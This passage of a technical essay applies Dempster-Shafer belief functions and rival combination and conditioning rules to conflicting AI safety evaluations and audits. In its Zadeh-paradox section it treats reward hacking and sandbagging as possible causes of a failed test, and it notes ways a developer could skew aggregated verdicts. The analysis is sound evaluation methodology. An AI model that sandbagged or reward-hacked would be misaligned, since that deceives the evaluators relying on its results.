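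p(safe) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.13 = 0.692

This Bayesian answer equals the pignistic probability, as it does for any two opposing findings of this form under these assumptions. But if only 10% of models meet the standard, the same calculation gives 0.018 / 0.09 = 0.2, far below the rule's lower bound of 0.615. So a decision-maker who uses the rule's answer as a probability is acting as though safe and unsafe models were about equally common, even though the answer may appear to be free of prior assumptions.

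The independence assumption matters just as much. Pinto Prieto lists it among the rule's main limitations, since many real sources are not independent. The rule multiplies 0.8 by 0.6 to get 0.48, which is correct only if the soundness of one evaluation carries no information about the soundness of the other. With the same reported masses, if A's evaluation is always sound when B's is, both are sound with probability 0.6, and after discarding that case the interval for "safe" is [0.5, 1]. If the two are sound together as rarely as possible, with probability 0.4, the interval shrinks to the single value 0.667. Evaluators who share data also risk counting it twice.

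Some critics would not combine A and B at all. In *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986), Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, proposed reading belief functions as summaries of database tables. Each row is an individual, and each source fills in one column with a set of possible answers. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013, written around 1986), Zadeh and Ralescu say that two sources are combinable only if some table matches both summaries without a contradiction in any row.

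A and B fail this test. In a table of 100 rows, A's column would have "safe" in 80 rows and B's would have "unsafe" in 60, so at least 40 rows would contain a contradiction. Two opposing findings fail whenever their masses add to more than 1, which is exactly when their intervals do not overlap. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replied with a different relational model, which represents masses as conditional distributions and in which Zadeh's conjecture does not restrict the use of Dempster's rule.

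Zadeh's objection holds if the masses are shares of one population of models, because then A and B cannot both be right, but it does not apply if the masses are probabilities that two evaluations were sound, because those probabilities don't describe a shared population. Zadeh's test is a good reason to ask evaluators which of the two their masses represent.

### Zadeh's example

In Zadeh's best-known objection to Dempster's rule, two doctors examine the same patient. One assigns probability 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumor, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumor. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule gives a brain tumor probability 1, even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

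The same thing can happen when evaluators investigate why a model failed a test. Suppose the possible causes are reward hacking (exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task), sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), and a bug in the test. One evaluator puts 0.99 on reward hacking and 0.01 on a test bug. The other puts 0.99 on sandbagging and 0.01 on a test bug.

| | Sandbagging, 0.99 | Test bug, 0.01 |
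|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, 0.99 | contradiction, 0.9801 | contradiction, 0.0099 |
| Test bug, 0.01 | contradiction, 0.0099 | test bug, 0.0001 |

κ is 0.9999. The only surviving product is 0.0001, and dividing it by 0.0001 gives a test bug a mass of 1. A developer who trusted this result would repair the test and stop investigating the model.

The result does not depend on the exact numbers. If the first evaluator had put 0.6 on reward hacking and 0.4 on a bug, the rule would still return a bug with certainty. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this independence from the inputs as more surprising than the original example and hard to accept in practical applications.

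Defenders of the rule can answer that ordinary probability gives the same result. Neither evaluator put any weight on a set of several answers, so both reports are plain probability functions. A Bayesian who treated the reports as independent evidence and started with equal probabilities would multiply the two functions answer by answer and rescale, which also gives a test bug a probability of 1. The first evaluator gave sandbagging a probability of exactly 0, and the second did the same for reward hacking. If both are right to rule these out, a bug is the only explanation left, however unlikely it seemed at first.

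This puts the fault in the reports rather than the rule. An evaluator who assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has probably not ruled out every other cause. Suppose each evaluator moves 0.01 from their main hypothesis to the whole frame, which represents "don't know". Each then has 0.98 on the main hypothesis, 0.01 on a bug and 0.01 on the whole frame. Before normalization, reward hacking and sandbagging each receive 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, a bug receives 0.0003 from three products of 0.0001, and the whole frame keeps 0.0001. Dividing by their total of 0.02 gives about 0.49 for reward hacking, 0.49 for sandbagging and 0.015 for a bug, with 0.005 uncommitted. This is a sensible summary of two confident evaluators who disagree.

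*Zadeh Example*, a note for a statistical software package, credits Rolf Haenni with showing in 2005 that the strange result comes more from the modelling than from the rule. Its own remodelled version gives the two doctors separate frames, because the first never considered concussion and the second never considered meningitis, and assumes only that the patient's disease is one of the two diagnoses. Applied to the failed test, this model gives "reward hacking or sandbagging" a belief of 0.9801 and a bug an interval of about [0.0001, 0.02]. A replacement rule that takes the union of the supported sets, where Dempster's rule takes their overlap, gives the same result.

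*DSmT*, a paper that promotes a rival framework, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original one open. This is true, but the original needs a solution only if the zeros are not meant literally, and in that case modifying the reports is the right response. A more serious objection is that the result depends heavily on how much weight each evaluator moves to "don't know", even when the amounts are tiny.

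| Weight each evaluator moves to "don't know" | Combined mass on a test bug |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.835 |
| 0.0001 | 0.340 |
| 0.001 | 0.057 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 |

No evaluator can tell from experience whether the chance of having overlooked something is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, yet that difference changes the answer from "almost certainly not a bug" to "probably a bug". The rule is also this sensitive when there are only two possible answers and both sources are nearly certain. If A had put 0.999 on "safe" and B 0.99 on "unsafe", the combined masses would be 0.909 and 0.090, so a difference of 0.009 between the sources would produce a ratio of about ten to one. The running example is much more stable, since lowering A's mass from 0.8 to 0.79 reduces the belief in "safe" only from 0.615 to 0.601.

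κ can be high even when the rule gives a reasonable result, so a threshold on κ is an unreliable test of when to distrust the rule. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that there is no theory for determining beforehand when the result is trustworthy, and that nobody should weaken the sources afterward merely to repair a bad answer. The examples support the first objection. In the repaired version of the failed-test case, the result is reasonable, but κ is still 0.98. Two evaluators who both report exactly 0.5 on "safe" and 0.5 on "unsafe" agree perfectly, but their κ is 0.5, slightly higher than the 0.48 for A and B. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which still cites Zadeh's example as a motivation for new rules, also criticizes κ for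 counting only the weight on contradictions and ignoring the structure of the sets involved.

A better safeguard is to set the weight on "don't know" before the evaluators see each other's results, and to base it on how often similar evaluations have proved unsound. An evaluation team whose past verdicts needed correction in one case out of twenty should not report 0.99 on a single cause. The team should also recalculate the result with somewhat more and somewhat less weight on "don't know". If the preferred answer changes, the combined masses are too sensitive to that weight to act on, and the money is better spent finding out which evaluation went wrong.

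## Other ways to treat conflicting evidence

Dempster's rule deletes the 0.48 of weight that A and B jointly place on contradictory answers and scales up the remaining 0.52. Critics of this deletion have proposed other rules, many of which start from the same products (0.32 on "safe", 0.12 on "unsafe" and 0.08 on the whole frame) and differ only in where they put the 0.48. Other methods change the two reports before multiplying them, so that less weight ends up in conflict.

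### Moving the conflict to "don't know"

Yager's rule (1987) adds κ to the weight on the whole frame. For A and B, that weight becomes 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.56, and the interval for "safe" is [0.32, 0.88]. *Describing and Quantifying Contradiction between Pieces of Evidence via Belnap Dunn Logic* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2023) describes this as treating conflicting evidence as equivalent to no information. The interval is wider than A's or B's, so readers can see that the question is open, but they can't see why unless κ is reported with it.

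Dubois and Prade's 1988 rule assigns each product of conflicting masses to the union of the two sets. The union of {safe} and {unsafe} is the whole frame, so with only two possible answers, the rule gives the same result as Yager's.

The rules differ when there are three possible answers. Suppose again that a model failed a test because of reward hacking, sandbagging or a bug in the test. One evaluator puts 0.8 on reward hacking and 0.2 on the whole frame, and another puts 0.6 on sandbagging and 0.4 on the whole frame. The four products are the same as for A and B, including the 0.48 from the conflicting answers. Yager's rule puts this 0.48 on all three causes together, so the interval for a bug is [0, 0.56]. Dubois and Prade's rule puts it on "reward hacking or sandbagging", so the interval for a bug is [0, 0.08]. A developer who used the second rule would have good reason to investigate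 the model before looking for a bug in the test.

Dubois and Prade's narrower answer depends on one of the two evaluators being right when they disagree. If both relied on the same faulty grading script, Dubois and Prade's rule puts a very low upper limit on the probability of the true explanation, while Yager's rule does not.

### Keeping the conflict visible

Smets's rule leaves the 0.48 on the empty set and doesn't rescale the other masses. The belief in "safe" is then 0.32 and its plausibility 0.40, out of the 0.52 assigned to nonempty sets. Smets allowed the frame to be incomplete (the open-world assumption) and interpreted the mass on the empty set as support for an answer outside it.

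This reading makes little sense for {safe, unsafe}. A model either meets the stated standard or does not, so there is no third answer to add. The 0.48 must instead come from an unsound evaluation, or from two evaluations that measured different things. The reading makes more sense for the failed test, where the model might have misread the instructions.

Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, notes that Smets's method normalizes the conflict away at the decision step, when it computes a pignistic probability. For A and B this gives (0.32 + 0.04) / 0.52 = 0.692, the same figure as under Dempster's rule. The conflict of 0.48 is useful as a warning only if someone investigates it before that step.

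The mass on the empty set also loses its meaning as reports accumulate. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* points out that this mass tends to 1 after many combinations, so a real problem can't be distinguished from a side effect of the arithmetic. Suppose all the evaluators agree, each reporting 0.7 on "safe", 0.1 on "unsafe" and 0.2 on "don't know". Combining two such reports still puts 0.14 on the empty set, combining ten puts 0.65 there, and combining twenty puts 0.88.

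Bílková and colleagues also keep the conflict, but they use a logic with four values, in which the available information may support a statement, contradict it, do both or do neither. In their encoding, A's 0.8 covers the cases in which some information supports "safe", and B's 0.6 covers those in which some information contradicts it. The two overlap in "both", which receives the 0.48. This requires neither rescaling nor the assumption that an answer is missing. However, the four values describe the evidence rather than the model, so a regulator still has to decide what to do when the evidence both supports and contradicts a model's safety.

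### Dividing the conflict between the evaluators

Proportional conflict redistribution returns the conflicting weight to the answers that produced it. Smarandache and Dezert, in *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion*, propose five versions, of which the fifth, PCR5, is the most refined. If one source puts a on X and the other puts b on Y, and X and Y contradict each other, their product a × b is divided in the ratio a to b:

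X receives a² × b / (a + b), and Y receives a × b² / (a + b)

For A and B, PCR5 divides the conflicting mass of 0.48 between "safe", which gets 0.48 × 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.274, and "unsafe", which gets 0.48 × 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.206. The totals are then 0.594 on "safe", 0.326 on "unsafe" and 0.08 on the whole frame, so the interval for "safe" is [0.594, 0.674]. In the version of Zadeh's example with reward hacking and sandbagging, PCR5 assigns about 0.4999 to each of those two explanations and only 0.0003 to a test bug. This is much closer to what the evaluators reported than the result of Dempster's rule, which assigns all the mass to a bug.

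*Tracking object's type changes with fuzzy based fusion rule* (2009) calls PCR5's redistribution mathematically better than Dempster's because the weight goes only to the sets involved in the conflict. Whether it is better depends on what the weights mean. If they are the probabilities that two independent evaluations were sound, the probability that only A's was sound is 0.32 and the probability that only B's was sound is 0.12. Given that exactly one was sound, the odds are about 73 to 27 in favor of A's, but PCR5 divides the conflicting weight 57 to 43. Smarandache and Dezert themselves say that there are infinitely many ways to choose the proportions and that any combination rule is somewhat ad hoc.

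PCR5 also leaves less weight uncommitted than Dempster's rule does (0.08 compared with 0.154), so anyone who dislikes Dempster's rule because it hides disagreement should have a stronger objection to PCR5.

### Changing the reports before combining them

Murphy's rule, from 2000, averages the mass functions of n reports and then uses Dempster's rule to combine the average with itself n − 1 times. The average of A and B is 0.4 on "safe", 0.3 on "unsafe" and 0.3 on the whole frame. Combining it with itself once gives 0.526, 0.355 and 0.118.

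A drawback of averaging is that a report of "don't know" changes the result. If A's pass is combined with a report from an evaluator who ran no tests, the belief in "safe" falls from 0.8 to 0.64. Smarandache and Dezert consider it essential that an ignorant source have no effect. This matters in practice for AI evaluations because a developer could reduce the effect of a damaging report by commissioning several more from evaluators who test nothing.

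Discounting moves part of a source's mass to "don't know" because the source may be unreliable. A discount rate of d multiplies the mass on each set smaller than the whole frame by 1 − d and moves the rest to the whole frame. Discounting both evaluators by half leaves A with 0.4 on "safe" and B with 0.3 on "unsafe". This lowers κ from 0.48 to 0.12, and Dempster's rule gives "safe" an interval of [0.318, 0.795].

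Whoever sets the discount rates can determine the verdict. Discounting only B by half gives an interval of [0.737, 0.921] for "safe". Discounting only A by half gives [0.211, 0.526], so "unsafe" becomes the better supported answer.

| Treatment | What happens to the conflict | Safe | Unsafe | Don't know | Interval for "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Deleted, rest rescaled | 0.615 | 0.231 | 0.154 | [0.615, 0.769] |
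| Yager | Moved to the whole frame | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.56 | [0.32, 0.88] |
| Dubois and Prade | Moved to the union | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.56 | [0.32, 0.88] |
| Smets | 0.48 kept on the empty set | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.08 | [0.32, 0.40] |
| PCR5 | Divided 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.594 | 0.326 | 0.08 | [0.594, 0.674] |
| Murphy | Reduced by averaging, then deleted | 0.526 | 0.355 | 0.118 | [0.526, 0.645] |
| Both discounted by half | Reduced to 0.12, then deleted | 0.318 | 0.205 | 0.477 | [0.318, 0.795] |

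"Safe" has more support than "unsafe" in every row, but the choice of rule can still change the decision of a regulator who requires a minimum level of belief. With a minimum of 0.5, the model would pass under Dempster's rule, PCR5 and Murphy's rule and fail under the others.

### When the order of reports matters

Smets's rule is associative, like Dempster's. Yager's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule and PCR5 are not, so their results can depend on the order in which reports arrive. Suppose a third evaluator, C, also passes the model with a weight of 0.8. Combining A with B and then adding C gives these results:

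| Rule | A and B first, then C | A and C first, then B |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | [0.906, 0.943] | [0.906, 0.943] |
| Yager | [0.768, 0.976] | [0.384, 0.976] |
| PCR5 | [0.843, 0.859] | [0.738, 0.754] |

Under Yager's rule, the belief in "safe" is twice as high if B's failure arrives before C's pass. The conflict between A and B has then already become ignorance, which C's pass can turn into support. If B's failure comes last, no later evidence can do this. A developer who controlled the publication dates could exploit this by publishing B's result before C's.

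The same problem has appeared in medicine. *On Kenn's Rule of Combination Applied to Breast Cancer Precision Therapy* (Dezert and Tchamova, 2023) gave a counterexample showing that a new rule for choosing cancer treatments was not associative, although its proponents had claimed it was. The rule's results therefore depended heavily on an ad hoc order of combination. Dezert and Tchamova argued that this casts doubt on whether the rule can support good treatment decisions.

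Smarandache and Dezert describe a remedy for Yager's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule and the PCR family. The analyst stores the raw products, including the mass on the empty set, combines each new report with them, and redistributes the conflict only at the end. Yager's rule then gives [0.384, 0.976] in either order. With Murphy's rule, averaging a new report with an earlier result gives the new report too much weight, so the analyst should keep all the original reports and average them afresh. Discounting causes no trouble if the analyst discounts each report once, before combining it with others by Dempster's rule.

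### Whether each rule encodes an assumption about who is wrong

One way to make sense of so many rules is to regard each as an assumption about which sources are wrong. Pichon (2019), in *Information correction and fusion using belief functions*, works this out in detail. The method lists every combination of reliable and unreliable sources, keeps the information from the reliable ones, and weights each case by its probability. Several rules then follow from simple assumptions:

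- If both sources are reliable, the result is Smets's rule.
- If each source may be unreliable, independently of the other, the result is discounting followed by Smets's rule, or by Dempster's rule after rescaling.
- If exactly one source is reliable, the result is a weighted average. With equal chances for A and B, the interval for "safe" is [0.4, 0.7].
- If at least one source is truthful and nobody knows which, the result is the disjunctive rule, which takes the union of every pair of sets. For A and B, this is the vacuous interval [0, 1].

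"Reliable" here refers to the masses as reported. A's 0.2 on "don't know" already allows for an unsound evaluation, so discounting A further means saying that its 0.8 was too high. Pichon also separates useless sources from untruthful ones. A grading script that assigns passes at random is useless, but one that swaps passes and failures is very informative once someone notices the swap. *Relevance and truthfulness in information correction and fusion* extends the approach to sources that lie.

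Dubois and Prade's rule fits the claim less well, because its assumption depends on what the sources report. It treats both sources as reliable when their answers are compatible and only one as right when they conflict. Pichon justifies this by arguing that an analyst who knows nothing about the sources can start by assuming that all of them are reliable, then relax that assumption until their reports are consistent. Doing this separately for each pair of sets yields Dubois and Prade's rule.

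Pichon describes an application to nuclear safety in which ten organizations estimated parameters for a power plant. Consistency was the highest plausibility that any single value retained, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one parameter, it was 0.19 assuming all ten organizations were reliable, 0.81 assuming nine were, and 1 assuming eight were. Assuming two were unreliable therefore removed the conflict and still left an informative answer.

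The strategy is riskier for AI safety. If we assume that at least two of A, B and C are reliable, the interval for "safe" is [0.64, 1]. The interval would be the same if B had reported "don't know", so B's finding has no effect. But a single evaluator who finds a failure can be right when all the others missed it, and a rule that relies on a consistent majority will discard that finding.

PCR5 and Murphy's rule fit the claim worst. PCR5 could be read as assuming that when sources conflict, one of them is right, with odds equal to the ratio of the reported weights. However, those odds do not follow from the sources' probabilities of being sound. Murphy's averaging step amounts to assuming that only one source is reliable. The next step combines the average with itself as though two independent sources had reported it, which narrows the interval from [0.4, 0.7] to [0.526, 0.645] without new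 evidence.

Different assumptions about conflict can also produce the same interval. Yager's rule treats both sources as uninformative when they conflict, while Dubois and Prade's rule assumes one of them is right, yet both give the same answer for A and B. Readers can't infer the assumption from the interval alone, so a report needs to state both. The choice of assumption can be based on an evaluator's record of how often it has been wrong.

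### Estimating a discount rate from a record

Pichon's method requires past cases in which the right answer is known. For each candidate discount rate, the analyst corrects the source's past reports, converts them into pignistic probabilities and measures the squared difference from the truth. The best rate is the one with the smallest average error. In a small example with four aircraft, the best rate was about two-thirds.

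Suppose A has issued 20 earlier verdicts, each with a weight of 0.8, and later evidence has settled all of them. After discounting at rate d, the pignistic probability of each verdict is 0.9 − 0.4d. The error is smallest when this probability equals the share of verdicts that were right. If A was right 18 times, no discount is needed. The best rate is 0.25 if A was right 16 times and 0.5 if it was right 14 times. For B, whose weight is 0.6, the probability is 0.8 − 0.3d, so a rate of 0.5 corresponds to 13 correct verdicts out of 20. Discounting both evaluators by half would therefore be right if their records were fairly poor.

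Twenty cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. With 14 correct verdicts, a 95% confidence interval for A's accuracy runs from about 46% to 88%, which is compatible with almost any discount from 0.05 to 1.

The record may also be biased in A's favor, because a pass counts as correct until someone finds a problem, and perhaps nobody looks. An analyst should at least use separate rates for passes and failures, which a confusion matrix (a table of verdicts against correct answers) can provide. Pichon, Mercier and colleagues (2015) likewise note in *Proposition and learning of some belief function contextual correction mechanisms* that a sensor's reliability may depend on the object it observes. For example, an evaluator might be good at detecting dangerous biological knowledge and poor at detecting deception.

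Without a record, Martin suggests estimating reliability from disagreement with the other sources. If c is a measure of a source's conflict with the rest, between 0 and 1, the source keeps this share of its mass:

(1 − c^λ)^(1/λ)

Martin's measure of conflict combines the distance between two mass functions with the degree to which the sets in one lie inside the sets in the other. In its stricter version, c is 0.354 for A and B. Martin illustrates the formula with two values of λ. With λ = 2, each evaluator keeps 94% of its mass and the interval for "safe" is [0.566, 0.756]. With λ = 1/2, each keeps only 16% and the interval widens to [0.120, 0.913]. Because the measure is symmetric, the method discounts both sources equally when there are only two, so it cannot identify which one is wrong.

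In recent work on conflict management, Li and colleagues try to learn more from past errors. They first sort past cases into groups with similar evidence. Whenever Dempster's rule gave the wrong answer in a case, they credit the source that came closest to the truth and penalize sources according to how much they distorted the result. This gives each source a separate weight for each group. For a new case, they mix the weighted average of the reports with the result of a version of Dubois and Prade's rule, using more of the latter when the reports conflict strongly.

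Li and colleagues tested this on 16 classification datasets from fields such as medicine, biology and geography, each with 63 to 1,000 cases. The sources were three decision trees, which are simple models that classify a case through a series of questions.

| Method | Accuracy, % | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Yager | 78.80 | 74.87 |
| Dubois and Prade | 80.18 | 76.20 |
| Dempster | 80.30 | 76.03 |
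| Murphy | 80.89 | 77.74 |
| Li and colleagues | 87.01 | 85.78 |

The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms, and 100 is perfect. The four older rules are within about two percentage points of one another in accuracy, a small difference given how much results varied between datasets. The larger gain came from a method that, unlike the older rules, uses labelled past cases. Removing the historical weights reduced performance more than removing any other component. The experiment suggests that learning about the sources helps more than refining the treatment of κ, at least where correct answers are plentiful. AI safety evaluators would first have to collect enough settled verdicts to learn from.

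## Fagin and Halpern's rule for updating a belief function

The rules described so far merge two reports, while Fagin and Halpern's rule revises one belief function after someone learns that an event has occurred, just as Bayes' rule revises a single probability function. An event is a statement the analyst now takes to be true, such as "the model passed the test". B's finding assigns 0.4 to "don't know", so it is not an event and the rule cannot use it directly.

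### Conditioning every compatible probability

Fagin-Halpern conditioning applies Bayes' rule to each probability function in the credal set behind a belief function and keeps the lowest and highest results. For a statement X and an event E:

Bel(X | E) = the lowest p(X | E), over all p compatible with Bel

Pl(X | E) = the highest p(X | E), over all p compatible with Bel

The urn from the earlier example holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a marble and announces that it is not blue. If all sixty of the non-red marbles are yellow, the drawn marble is red with probability 30/90 = 1/3. If thirty are yellow, the probability is 30/60 = 1/2, and if none are, the drawn marble must be red. The interval for red is therefore [1/3, 1].

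Nobody has to search the whole credal set to find these limits, because Fagin and Halpern give a formula for each:

Bel(X | E) = Bel(X ∩ E) / [Bel(X ∩ E) + Pl(not-X ∩ E)]

Pl(X | E) = Pl(X ∩ E) / [Pl(X ∩ E) + Bel(not-X ∩ E)]

Here not-X ∩ E means that E is true and X is false. The first formula comes from writing p(X | E) as p(X ∩ E) divided by the sum of p(X ∩ E) and p(not-X ∩ E). This ratio is lowest when p(X ∩ E) is as small as possible and p(not-X ∩ E) is as large as possible. A single probability function can achieve both by assigning each undivided block of mass to not-X ∩ E if the block allows that, and otherwise to answers outside E if possible. For red marbles, the formulas give (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3) = 1/3 and (1/3) / (1/3 + 0) = 1, as the count did.

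The rule requires Bel(E) to be above 0. Otherwise some function in the credal set gives E a probability of 0, and Bayes' rule would divide by zero. The marble example meets this requirement because the thirty red marbles guarantee that "not blue" has a probability of at least 1/3. When Bel(E) is 0, Gong and Meng still apply the formulas, which amounts to leaving out the functions that give E a probability of 0.

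Fagin and Halpern also proved that the result is always another belief function. They regard this as their main technical result, and it is not obvious, since the lower bounds of a credal set often don't form a belief function. An analyst can therefore write the updated belief function as a mass function and continue computing with it. In the urn, the new masses are 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {red, yellow}. The formulas are older than the proof and appear in Dempster's 1967 paper and several later works, none of which cited another as the source.

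The same operation works on any credal set, including those that no belief function can represent. In general, it is called the generalised Bayes rule. Suppose again that 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe models pass a test, but that the analyst's starting probability for "safe" could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. After a pass, the lowest starting value becomes 0.18 / 0.42 = 0.43 and the highest becomes 0.72 / 0.78 = 0.92, so the new interval is [0.43, 0.92]. After a failure, the interval is [0.03, 0.36].

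An analyst who starts with [0, 1] learns nothing from this test. The credal set then includes functions that assign probability 1 to the model being safe and others that assign it 0, and no test result can change those values. Gong and Meng prove that the generalised Bayes rule can never sharpen a vacuous interval, however strong the evidence. The usual remedy is to exclude the most extreme priors, as the imprecise Dirichlet model does for counts of passes and failures. But someone then has to decide which priors are too extreme, and with few tests that decision affects the answer.

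### Dempster conditioning

Dempster's rule can also handle an event, by treating it as a second source that puts a mass of 1 on E. The rule intersects every set with E, drops the sets that have nothing in common with E and rescales the rest. This is Dempster conditioning. With a double bar to distinguish it from Fagin and Halpern's version, its formulas are:

Pl(X || E) = Pl(X ∩ E) / Pl(E)

Bel(X || E) = 1 − Pl(not-X || E)

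The two methods give different results for the urn. Dempster conditioning moves the mass of 2/3 from {blue, yellow} to {yellow}, so red has a probability of exactly 1/3 and yellow exactly 2/3. Fagin-Halpern conditioning puts the same 2/3 on {red, yellow}. Dezert, Tchamova and Han analyze a similar urn in *Total Belief Theorem and Generalized Bayes' Theorem* and call the first transfer optimistic and the second cautious. They consider Dempster's result wrong because it excludes probabilities that the contents of the urn allow.

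Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021) explain in *Comment* that Dempster conditioning first discards every probability function in the credal set except those that make E as likely as possible, and only then applies Bayes' rule. "Not blue" is most likely if the urn contains no blue marbles, in which case red has a probability of 1/3. Because Dempster conditioning uses only some of the functions that Fagin-Halpern conditioning uses, its interval always lies within the Fagin-Halpern interval. The two intervals are the same when each block of mass lies either wholly inside E or wholly outside it, because every function then gives E the same probability, so none are discarded.

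A narrower interval is better only if there was a good reason to discard the other functions. If the announcement had been that the urn contains no blue marbles, the sixty marbles that aren't red would all be yellow, and 1/3 would be the right answer. The announcement that one drawn marble is not blue leaves every mixture of blue and yellow possible, so [1/3, 1] is right. Writers on imprecise probability call the first kind of update "revision", because it changes what the analyst believes about the urn, and the second "focusing", because it applies unchanged beliefs to a particular case.

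Smets (2013), in *About Updating*, illustrates revision with an election. On a Monday, 100 voters each list the candidates they might still vote for:

| Candidates listed | Voters |
|---|---|
| a | 5 |
| a, b | 8 |
| a, b, c | 15 |
| b, c, d | 21 |
| a, b, c, d | 29 |
| d, e | 22 |

That night, candidates a and b die in a car accident. The 15 voters who had listed a, b and c must now choose c. If the 13 who had listed only a or b stay at home, 87 people vote, and c receives between 15 and 65 of their votes, or 17% to 75%. Dempster conditioning on {c, d, e} gives exactly this interval.

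Now suppose that both candidates survive, the election goes ahead, and someone later asks what share of the votes for c, d and e went to c. The 15 voters who listed a, b and c may all have chosen a, so c's share could be 0, and the correct interval is Fagin and Halpern's, from 0 to 75%. The masses and the event are the same in both stories. Smets concludes that no single updating rule is good for every case, and that the choice needs thought each time.

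A test result is usually more like the drawn marble than the car accident, because it is an observation of one model and does not remove any other possibility from the world. This favors Fagin-Halpern conditioning when the masses describe how common different kinds of model are, but Dempster's rule has its own justification when they describe the strength of testimony. Augustin and Schollmeyer quote Shafer's 1990 warning that people who make up numbers as lower bounds on true probabilities, and then combine them by Dempster's rule, are likely to get "erroneous and misleading results".

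### The three prisoners as an audit

Fagin and Halpern compare the two methods on a well-known puzzle. One of three prisoners, chosen at random, will be pardoned, and the other two will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully names b. The question is whether this answer improves a's chance of living.

The puzzle carries over to an audit. A model is sound, flawed in area X or flawed in area Y, each with probability 1/3. The auditor knows which, and must name one area found clean. The auditor has to name Y if the model is flawed in X, and X if it is flawed in Y, but can name either if the model is sound. The auditor says "X is clean", and a regulator wants to know how likely it is that the model is sound.

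To answer this, the frame has to include what the auditor says as well as the condition of the model. The mass function is:

| Condition of the model | What the auditor can say | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | "X is clean" or "Y is clean" | 1/3, undivided |
| Flawed in X | "Y is clean" | 1/3 |
| Flawed in Y | "X is clean" | 1/3 |

The missing quantity is the probability that the auditor names X when the model is sound. Call it δ. The probability that the model is sound and the auditor names X is δ/3, and the probability that it is flawed in Y and the auditor names X is 1/3. Bayes' rule therefore gives:

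p(sound | "X is clean") = (δ/3) / (δ/3 + 1/3) = δ / (1 + δ)

If the auditor chooses at random, δ = 1/2 and the regulator's probability that the model is sound stays at 1/3. If δ = 0, the probability is 0, because this auditor would have said "Y is clean" about a sound model. If δ = 1, it is 1/2.

Fagin-Halpern conditioning allows every value of δ and gives the interval [0, 1/2]. "Sound and names X" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/3, while "flawed and names X" has a belief and plausibility of 1/3, so the lower limit is 0 / (0 + 1/3) = 0 and the upper limit is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2.

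Dempster conditioning gives exactly 1/2. The plausibility that the auditor names X is 2/3, so the plausibility of "sound" is (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. The plausibility of "flawed" is also 1/2, so the belief in "sound" is 1/2 too. The two values match because Dempster conditioning moves all the undivided mass for a sound model to "X is clean", as if the auditor named X whenever possible. Fagin and Halpern show that Dempster conditioning always gives the correct limits for an altered process that produces an outcome in E whenever possible, a process they call "somewhat unnatural".

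The assumption looks worse when the regulator considers the auditor's other possible answer. If the auditor had said "Y is clean", Dempster conditioning would again have given 1/2, but this time as if the auditor named Y whenever possible, and no auditor can follow both policies.

| Auditor's habit with sound models | "Sound" after "X is clean" | "Sound" after "Y is clean" |
|---|---|---|
| Always names X | 1/2 | 0 |
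| Chooses at random | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always names Y | 0 | 1/2 |
| Unknown, Fagin-Halpern conditioning | [0, 1/2] | [0, 1/2] |
| Unknown, Dempster conditioning | 1/2 | 1/2 |

No habit yields 1/2 in both columns. A regulator who uses Dempster conditioning raises the probability of "sound" from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the auditor says, which exposes the regulator to a sure loss. Fagin-Halpern conditioning avoids the sure loss, but it widens the interval to [0, 1/2] after either answer, which is called dilation. According to Gong and Meng, [0, 1/2] is nevertheless the most widely accepted solution to the puzzle. A third method, the geometric rule, keeps only the probability functions that make the auditor's statement as unlikely as possible. It gives 0 after both answers, which no habit can produce.

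Precise conditioning can go wrong in the same way, so belief functions are not the source of the problem. Suppose the regulator uses the simpler frame {sound, flawed in X, flawed in Y} and treats "X is clean" as the event that there is no flaw in X. That leaves two equally likely answers, so ordinary conditioning gives "sound" a probability of 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern examine when this shortcut works in *Updating Probabilities*. It is correct only if the auditor is equally likely to make the statement in every case in which it would be true. The auditor has to say "X is clean" when the flaw is in Y, so the auditor would also have to say it whenever the model is sound. The shortcut would then fail for "Y is clean", because the auditor would never say that about a sound model.

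The regulator can remove the ambiguity by selecting area X in advance and requiring the auditor to report on X, whatever the result. The auditor then has no choice to make, and always reports "X is clean" for sound models and models flawed in Y, and "X is flawed" for models flawed in X. After "X is clean", the probability of "sound" is 1/2 under precise, Dempster and Fagin-Halpern conditioning alike. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the shortcut is guaranteed to work, whatever the probabilities, only when the possible statements do not overlap. In the original audit they do overlap, because "X is clean" and "Y is clean" are both true of a sound model. The same problem arises when a developer runs many safety tests and publishes one good result, since readers need to know how the developer chose it.

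If the audit has already taken place, information about the auditor's habits can narrow the interval. Suppose past audits suggest that this auditor names X for between 40% and 60% of sound models. Fagin-Halpern conditioning then gives [0.286, 0.375] instead of [0, 0.5]. Assuming that δ is exactly 1/2 would give a single number, but as Gong and Meng point out, nothing in the story supports that assumption. An auditor might name the areas in alphabetical order, or prefer the one with the cheaper tests.

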